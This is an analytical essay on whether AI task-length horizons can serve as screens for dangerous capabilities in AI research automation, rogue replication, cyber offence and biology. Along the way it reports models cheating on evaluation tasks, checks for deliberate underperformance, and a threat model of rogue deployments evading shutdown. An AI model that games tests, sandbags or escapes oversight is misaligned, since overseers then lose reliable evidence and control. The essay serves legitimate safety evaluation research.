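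OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. GPT-5's predecessor, o3, had a horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a tenfold speed-up or to be capable of rogue replication, and that this would probably stay true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

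METR wanted that margin because both dangers can arise inside a company before release. If it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to add safeguards would already have passed by the time it got access to the model. However, defining the margin as a size of improvement is circular, because nobody knows how large the next improvement is until they measure the next model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR used a period of six months instead.

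It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and checked that this fitted the trend in earlier models. It then resampled its data many times, each time estimating the current horizon and its growth rate and projecting the horizon forward. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

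That figure is cautious. Extrapolating from 2 hours 42 minutes over the same period, including the extra 60 days, gives about five and a half hours if horizons double every seven months and about nine hours if they double every four. METR allowed a further margin and said that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

The last step was to compare a 20-hour time horizon with the two dangers. A model at that level would still fail more than half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so the model would also often fail at day-long tasks.

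METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would need much more reliability than this. If researchers spend more than a tenth of the original working time reviewing and correcting a model's code, they can't become ten times faster, even if the model writes the code instantly. Rogue replication would need reliability too, because the model would face fraud investigators and police.

### The checks and the exception

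METR also looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model. Giving the model more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's. The model failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. METR reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor for some of them, and found no sign of it. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples, and METR admitted that it might not find direct evidence even if the model were holding back.

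Some of the case relies on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in effective training compute. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR excluded sudden breaks in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation. This exception is serious because the developer would normally be the first to know about a breakthrough. An outside evaluator who relies on a projection therefore also has to rely on the developer to disclose any breakthrough.

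### Where concern would begin

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described 20 hours as below the level it considered necessary for catastrophic risk, but didn't say how far below. A developer therefore couldn't use 20 hours as a trigger level without knowing where danger is thought to begin.

How close the model could come to 20 hours depends on scoring. METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had clearly cheated, and it identified seven tasks that may have been unfair to the model. The last column below multiplies each horizon by about five, the factor separating METR's worst case from its central estimate.

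| Scoring | Horizon in November 2025 | Rough worst case for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main method | 2 hours 42 minutes | 13 hours 25 minutes (METR's figure) |
| Without the seven tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes | 17 hours |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes | 19 hours |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes | 26 hours |

With both changes, the rough projection exceeds 20 hours. METR called the 5-hour figure "far from concerning", and it had good reason not to use it as the main estimate, because it had looked for unfair tasks only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise the score. Still, a screen should lean towards overestimating, so the case for 20 hours as an upper bound is weaker than it first appears.

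The suite could hardly have confirmed a 20-hour horizon anyway. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic had used task length as a screen since 2024. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the early skills needed for autonomous replication directly triggered stronger safeguards (ASL-3). *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, quotes the boundary used for Claude 3. A model crossed it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, and succeeding in one attempt in ten counted as a pass. IAPS objected that this boundary was hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

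Anthropic's policy of October 2024 replaced that boundary with a checkpoint, the ability to carry out "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. If a model couldn't do this, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the model having reached its much higher threshold for automated AI research. A model that reached that threshold would need at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also expected to need protection against theft by states and a strong argument about the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

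The checkpoint therefore worked as a screen. A model that passed it might not be dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer so easily rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, posted on LessWrong, a critic complained that Anthropic had downgraded the replication skills to a checkpoint without explaining why. The complaint is reasonable, since the same evidence now had weaker consequences. But the checkpoint was well designed as a screen, because it was far enough below the threshold to leave a margin and it tested the relevant kind of work.

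Anthropic's checkpoint and a task horizon measure slightly different things. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of two-hour tasks, so it can't reliably do a wide range of them. GPT-5's horizon passed two hours in August 2025, but an evaluator could reasonably have said that the model had not reached the checkpoint.

By February 2026, the distinction between screen and target hardly mattered. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

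### When every frontier model triggers the screen

A trigger level of two hours would have flagged every flagship model mentioned so far from GPT-5 onwards. The screen still exempts small and old models, but a developer can't use it to decide which of its leading models needs more attention. A developer could raise the trigger, but METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, which is still below the level that METR considered safe in 2025.

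This happened quickly. Time horizons grow from 2 hours to 16 in three doublings, which take a year if horizons double every four months and about nine months if they double every 89 days. METR published its notice about the 16-hour limit nine months after GPT-5's release, in the update that added Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had already warned that the suite might not work beyond about eight hours. METR built longer tasks, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated" too.

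In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the runs. R&D World reports that one method gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of its figures robust. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may well be right, but METR couldn't have reached it by comparing a horizon with a trigger level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

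### What developers and METR use instead

Anthropic's survey shows how hard the judgement becomes without a working benchmark. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

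Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. After Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, four chose "unlikely" and one never answered the question directly. Anthropic may have been right that they had misunderstood. But it followed up selectively on answers that implied a higher risk, a form of verification bias that made it less likely to discover that someone had been too optimistic.

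METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied partly on its own evaluations and partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. Evidence from public use is useful, but a developer can't have it before release.

METR also pointed out that full automation is too high a threshold for this danger. AI progress could still become much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A developer that tests only whether a model can fully replace a researcher could miss this acceleration.

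A better domain test would measure the speed-up itself, as METR has tried to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR then began a larger trial with newer models. By February 2026, METR thought AI was speeding programmers up, but it no longer trusted the method. Some programmers wouldn't take part, or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the raw data probably understated the effect. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

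METR has since moved most of its attention from individual models to companies, as it planned in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. Its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, evaluators combined benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. They also studied how the companies used their models, what had gone wrong internally, and whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

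METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* organises this work around three questions: what a developer's internal incidents show about its models' aims, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. METR ran one exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. During this time it also continued to evaluate some individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

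With this approach, leading companies are assessed closely on a schedule, whatever their models' general scores. That seems right if their models would trigger the screen every time anyway. It doesn't solve the problem for smaller developers, because METR needs a great deal of access and labour for each assessment.

### Good scores on clean tasks

A long horizon can still produce a false alarm, even in this domain. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while research often involves vague aims and results that only an expert can judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In one small METR test on real software projects, an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

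OpenAI's own research problems show a similar gap. OpenAI built a test from 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 solved 2% of them. For a model with a horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, METR's usual curve predicts a success rate of about 25% on eight-hour tasks and 8% on 40-hour tasks, and it falls to 2% only at around 200 hours.

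Part of this gap comes from how OpenAI chose the problems. Skilled people had already been stuck on them for a day, so the problems were probably harder than ordinary tasks of the same length. Because of this selection and the small sample of 20 problems, the comparison can't provide a correction factor. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a model with a time horizon of several hours can do any research task of that length.

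More recent agents have very long horizons on some kinds of work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR reports that agents can now complete versions that would take people weeks. The task looks a lot like the Flash game that METR used in November 2025 as an example of what models would probably still fail at over the next six months.

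The forecast was too low for this kind of task, though it covered only OpenAI's models. But METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement. They do best when they can easily check their own progress, such as when rebuilding a program or searching for vulnerabilities. So a model's task horizon on such work may rise far above 20 hours while the model still cannot run a research programme.

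### Skills that the tasks leave out

The time horizon is a weaker screen for rogue replication than for AI research. To replicate, a model would need money or stolen computing power, a way to set up copies of itself, and a way to evade people trying to shut it down. Setting up copies is ordinary software work, but in METR's tasks there is generally no one trying to catch the model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

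The Frontier Risk Report found that this unevenness had continued in 2026. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the report, though that was not self-replication.

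A single score for replication wouldn't be very informative either. Suppose replication takes five steps in a row, and a model succeeds at each step one time in ten, the pass rate in Anthropic's test for Claude 3. The model would complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed in 59% of attempts. A model that did four steps perfectly but could never pay for a server would never replicate, although its average score would be 80%.

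For most models, these missing skills make false alarms more likely than missed cases, because a model with a long horizon may still be unable to survive on its own. Missed cases are still possible if a person or another program handles the difficult parts. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any general ability, and a model with a modest horizon might do the same if someone had already arranged the money and servers and written the software to set up each copy. A developer can check for this only by testing the steps separately, including tests in which the model gets help with the steps it can't do.

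## Cyber tests: when skill in one domain grows faster

METR's task suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and breaking into a computer system takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code, running programs and recovering from mistakes. A long task horizon should therefore be a warning sign for cyber skill too. But the overlap is only partial, so cyber skill could grow faster than the general score. Several researchers have measured task horizons for cyber work separately, so the two can be compared.

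### Task horizons for cyber work

In July 2025 the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months. METR's horizon for software work was about ten times as long.

Some of that gap probably comes from the human completion times used for comparison. Only one of the five benchmarks had recorded times, and those were for the first team to solve each problem in an international competition. Such teams are likely to be much faster than the professionals METR hired, which makes a model's horizon look shorter. Peters estimated the other times, mostly with help from AI. He also ran each model only once per task, and the small o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which he thought was most likely noise. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*,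 added that all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which cover only a narrow range of real attacks.

Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, which repeated the study with ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three hours. That horizon is 30 times the earlier one, but about eight months of growth at the earlier rate would only have tripled it. The better human times and a more generous setup probably explain most of the difference, so the two horizons shouldn't be joined into one trend.

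The longest-running official series comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models. The institute timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It mainly reports the 80% horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

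| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by the AI Security Institute | 80% | 4.2 months |

Up to February 2026, cyber horizons grew no faster than software horizons. They may have grown slightly more slowly, but the difference between doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to mean much.

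In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models did substantially better than either of the institute's trends predicted. The institute could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once the institute removed the token limit. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

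### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, so the AI Security Institute also uses cyber ranges. In one called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that no model had completed before.

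*How good is Mythos?* argues that the first result does not imply a large jump, since Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. This is a good point, because the share of attempts that a model finishes can rise abruptly while its skill improves steadily. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of attempts. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. The average number of steps completed better reflects how much a model has improved, but the share of finished attempts is closer to what an attacker cares about.

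GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the institute later reported 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the institute's data don't show whether GPT-5.5 performs better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview.

The ranges also don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm, and they go out of date quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building its hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help. The institute also saw both models conduct original security research, which it had not observed before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive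 cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the method for Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

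The lead was clearest in exploiting flaws that someone had already identified. Epoch AI saw less evidence of a jump in finding new ones. Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. So even within cyber, one skill can jump while a related one improves more gradually.

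The published scores for Mythos Preview don't establish that its cyber skill jumped while its general skill stayed on trend. Epoch AI's table of general scores doesn't include the model. Anthropic has published its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, but *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that it released only a graph, so readers have to extract the values themselves. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made as much general progress in two months as would normally take half a year, which would mean that the general score jumped too.

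METR reported a task horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is the limit of what its task suite can measure. But METR tested an early version, while the seven-month lead that Epoch reported is for the stronger version that partners received in April. Epoch found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. Comparing METR's horizon with the April version's cyber score would therefore exaggerate any gap between general and cyber ability.

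GPT-5.5 allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch's general frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend from OpenAI's o1-mini, the first model in the series, gives a score of about 159 for late April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. So GPT-5.5 was roughly on the general trend and about three months ahead of the cyber trend, which is a small but real difference.

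### Which triggers would have fired

An absolute trigger of eight hours on METR's suite would have fired for Mythos Preview regardless of how fast its cyber skill had grown, since even the early version scored at least 16 hours. The developer would then have run the domain tests and discovered the jump in cyber skill.

A relative trigger might not have fired. Suppose a developer repeats its domain tests whenever Epoch's general score has risen by seven points, which is half a year of normal growth. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.2 points more than GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, and 5.4 points more than GPT-5.2, from December. A developer that had last run full tests on either model would have skipped GPT-5.5, even though the institute found it far above the previous cyber trend. (OpenAI does not use such a rule.)

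A trigger based on a forecast is weaker still, because someone has to predict the pace correctly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Axios pointed out that GPT-5.5 cast doubt on that estimate within weeks. A seven-month jump in a single release would also use up a six-month safety margin.

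Faster growth in cyber does not by itself defeat an absolute trigger, but it can wear away the margin. As an invented example, suppose that danger begins at a cyber horizon of eight hours and that models' general horizons are currently twice their cyber horizons. Danger then begins at a general horizon of 16 hours, and a trigger at eight hours leaves a margin of a factor of two. If cyber horizons double every c months and general ones every g months, the cyber horizon gains a factor of two on the general one in

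1 / (1/c − 1/g) months

With c at 3 and g at 4.2, this takes 10.5 months. At that point, models reach the danger level and the trigger at the same time, and later models become dangerous before they reach the trigger. At the rates measured up to February 2026, with c at 4.7, the margin would grow slowly instead. A developer can keep an absolute trigger safe by checking this ratio regularly and lowering the trigger when cyber skill gains on general skill.

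OpenAI's ratings show no sign that models became dangerous before reaching a reasonable trigger. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber at launch, which it did as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating followed about seven months later. GPT-5.3-Codex set a new record on Epoch's general index, and Astra was OpenAI's flagship, so almost any general screen would have sent both to domain tests. However, any missed cases would be among lower-scoring models, which rarely get tests as thorough.

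### Models tuned for security work

The most obvious way to make cyber skill grow faster than general skill is to train for it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security-specific model for approved defenders. A general screen is unlikely to miss a security version of a frontier model, because the general model would already have triggered the screen. The more worrying case is a small model that scores well below the trigger on general metrics but has been trained heavily on security.

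None of these studies measured such a model on both a general and a cyber index, so it is unclear how far this kind of training can separate the two scores. The small o4-mini's lead in Peters's first study is not an example of this, because o4-mini was a general model and its lead was probably due to chance.

Epoch AI mentions a claim by the security start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a known flaw can be much easier than finding it unaided in a large program, and a model that finds a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. The claim is therefore not evidence that small models match Mythos Preview, but it is a reason to run cheap cyber tests on them.

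### Better tools and bigger budgets

An unchanged model can also become more dangerous after the screen, when people give it better tools or let it work for longer. The best measurement of this comes from the Lyptus study, in which a larger token budget raised the same model's cyber horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. An eight-hour trigger on the cyber horizon would have flagged the model only with the larger budget.

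Attackers can afford the larger token limit. At 50 million tokens, the AI Security Institute paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. A bigger budget would probably raise the general horizon as well, so a screen with a small budget underestimates both general and cyber skill, which isn't quite the same as cyber skill outrunning the general score. A developer can partly avoid this by screening with as large a budget as an attacker is likely to use.

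The evidence on tools is less clear. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises that novices found very difficult with the frontier chatbots of August 2025, even with eight hours to work on them. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of these exercises with agent tools that anyone can install. But the models also improved over the same period, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give novices the old models with the new tools.

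### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Its developer can't withdraw it after discovering a danger, so missing a dangerous capability is worse than it would be for a closed model. Leading open-weight models have lower general scores than frontier models, so they are more likely to fall below a trigger.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, finds a lag of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. It also reports that one open-weight model (apparently GLM-5.3) could not be distinguished from a restricted one (apparently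 Mythos Preview) four months later.

The next table uses the institute's comparisons to show which closed models performed similarly on cyber, with Epoch's general scores in brackets. These scores are a better guide than a lag in months to whether a model's cyber skill is high for its general score, because the closed models used for comparison did not all have leading general scores.

| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results on narrow cyber tasks | Closed model nearest on the 32-step range |
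|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Opus 4.6 (155.0) and GPT-5.3-Codex (156.2) | Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (149.2) | Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models whose general scores were three or four points higher. That gap equals about three months of normal progress, though the uncertainty in the scores is nearly as large. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as its general score predicted. On the cyber range, both models did worse than their general scores predicted. A general screen might therefore slightly underestimate an open-weight model's individual cyber skills and overestimate its ability to carry out a whole attack.

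A larger gap appears in tests by the security company Forescout, described in *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* by the organisers of the Black Hat MEA security conference. Only two models completed the hardest task, Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 had a general score of 148.2, so a trigger set at 150 would have exempted it from testing. Its score was almost seven points below that of Opus 4.6, or about half a year of normal progress.

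This is the closest example of a measured missed case in cyber, but it rests on one task in a security vendor's test, and completing that task does not mean that a model has reached a capability threshold. Forescout drew the moderate conclusion that some public models can now find and exploit flaws on their own, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

Price may matter as much as the lag. The institute estimates that one attempt at the range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek. If each had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. Security staff would probably notice so many failures on a well-defended network, but might not on a neglected one. A screen based on a 50% success rate gives little warning about a cheap model that succeeds only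 occasionally.

### Does cyber skill follow coding skill?

If cyber skill comes mostly from general coding ability, a developer has less reason to worry about a cyber specialist that scores below the trigger. Several findings support this. Cyber and software horizons doubled at similar rates until early 2026, and chat models' general scores correlated closely with their knowledge of hazardous cybersecurity. METR's suite also tests some cyber skill directly, so improving at cyber should raise a model's task horizon at least a little.

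The argument supports screening with coding or long agentic tasks, but not with every general index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general scores. An index that averages the two can understate a Claude model's coding skill and, if cyber skill follows coding skill, its cyber skill too. Weak mathematics doesn't lower the task horizon in this way.

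METR's suite includes cyber tasks, but it produces one combined horizon, so a large gain on those tasks may raise it only slightly. A developer that already runs the suite could report the cyber results separately with almost no extra work. The estimate would be noisy because it would rest on few tasks, but it might show that a model is much stronger at cyber tasks than its combined horizon indicates.

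When an open-weight model stalls partway through the range, the AI Security Institute can't tell whether it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If it lacks the planning ability, a general agentic metric should predict the stall well. But a person or a better scaffold might supply the missing planning, and GLM-5.2's results on narrow tasks suggest that it already has many of the individual skills.

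## Biological and chemical tests: when the general score says little

In cyber, a person can sometimes supply the planning that a model lacks. This is the usual case in biology, because the main concern there is a model that advises someone who does the work by hand. The person sets the goal, keeps track of what went wrong and decides what to ask next. The model only has to answer a series of short questions, which a model with a short task horizon may do very well.

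### Hundreds of short questions

METR counts a task as long only if it forms one coherent piece of work, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with access to models sent about 23 prompts a day. Average attendance was 37 sessions, which makes roughly 850 prompts each. The project lasted eight weeks, but participants used the models mostly for short tasks.

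METR's suite also contains almost no laboratory work, partly because its tasks need automatic scoring. Checking whether a novice got sound advice about a failed experiment is harder to automate than checking whether code runs. Human working time would also be an awkward measure of difficulty in a laboratory, since people spend much of that time waiting for cells to grow.

Anthropic designed its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 to stop users from extracting long chains of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The user connects the steps in such a chain, so its length depends more on the user's persistence than on the model's time horizon.

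In tests, ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, was clearly better at giving advice than at acting independently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They rated its answers on protocols and troubleshooting about as good as a subject-matter expert's. It did worse on agentic tasks such as operating biological design software, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. A general agentic metric mostly measures the ability to act independently.

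Agentic skill still helped on some tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that ChatGPT agent was roughly level with OpenAI's o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and comparing several sources. ChatGPT agent answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was very small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. The result still suggests that a longer horizon can go with better advice, so the horizon has some value as a guide here, though not much.

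### An eight-hour trigger in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, when task horizons were still short. This makes it possible to check what a general trigger would have done.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In July OpenAI treated a model as High in biology and chemistry for the first time, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted. That model was ChatGPT agent, and in August OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

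A forum commenter, tdko, gave METR's time horizons as about 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 90 minutes for o3. METR's list of measured models doesn't include ChatGPT agent, so the nearest substitute is o3, which belongs to the same family. METR (2026) later re-estimated these horizons on its larger task suite, and most rose.

| Model | Biological decision | Horizon as first published | Horizon on the larger suite |
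|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | About 80 minutes | 101 minutes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | None (o3: about 90 minutes) | None (o3: 121 minutes) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 3 hours 30 minutes |

An eight-hour trigger, which would have led to cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, would have required no biological tests of any of these models. The choice of column makes no difference. Even in December 2025, seven months after Anthropic's decision, METR's estimate for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 was under five hours. (Neither company used such a trigger, and both ran biological tests.)

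A lower trigger would have caught all three, but only if it were very low. Suppose concern begins at a horizon of 80 minutes, horizons double every four months and the developer screens every six months. By the earlier calculation, the trigger is then 80 / 2.8, or about 28 minutes. According to tdko, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of 39 minutes, which was noticeably short for a leading model of mid-2025. So the trigger would have flagged every leading model and screened out only small or old ones.

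Biology and cyber also seem to need different trigger levels. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent was comparable to o3 in cyber and below its High threshold. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber at launch came out in February 2026, about seven months after ChatGPT agent. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 3.4-fold in seven months, so the trigger for biological tests should be less than a third of the trigger for cyber tests. This ratio is rough because OpenAI's two thresholds describe different harms and both decisions were precautionary.

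A relative trigger might also have failed. OpenAI said that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that ChatGPT agent was only an incremental improvement. It believed that gains that each looked minor could together take a model across the threshold. A developer that compared each release only with its predecessor could have crossed the threshold without testing, as in the earlier example.

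### Precaution and the laboratory trial

None of this proves that a dangerous model would have gone untested. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule the danger out. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The trial by Hong and colleagues somewhat supports the view that these were false alarms. Participants with model access could use Opus 4 and o3 from the first day and GPT-5 from early August, but they were no more likely to complete the core sequence than participants with only the internet (5.2% versus 6.6%).

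Results for single tasks varied more. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and could be due to chance. In molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the group with models was no better at requesting the right materials.

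Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those using models became less confident between the second week and the eighth. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or when an answer is wrong, whereas most biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical terms.

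The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it does not clear these models. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. They estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a base of 6.6%, doubled odds would mean that about 12% of people finished, and that increase could matter a great deal for a weapon.

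The trial also tested only novices. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, since they already have laboratory experience and judgement. The experts expected novices to struggle, because the model still made errors that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

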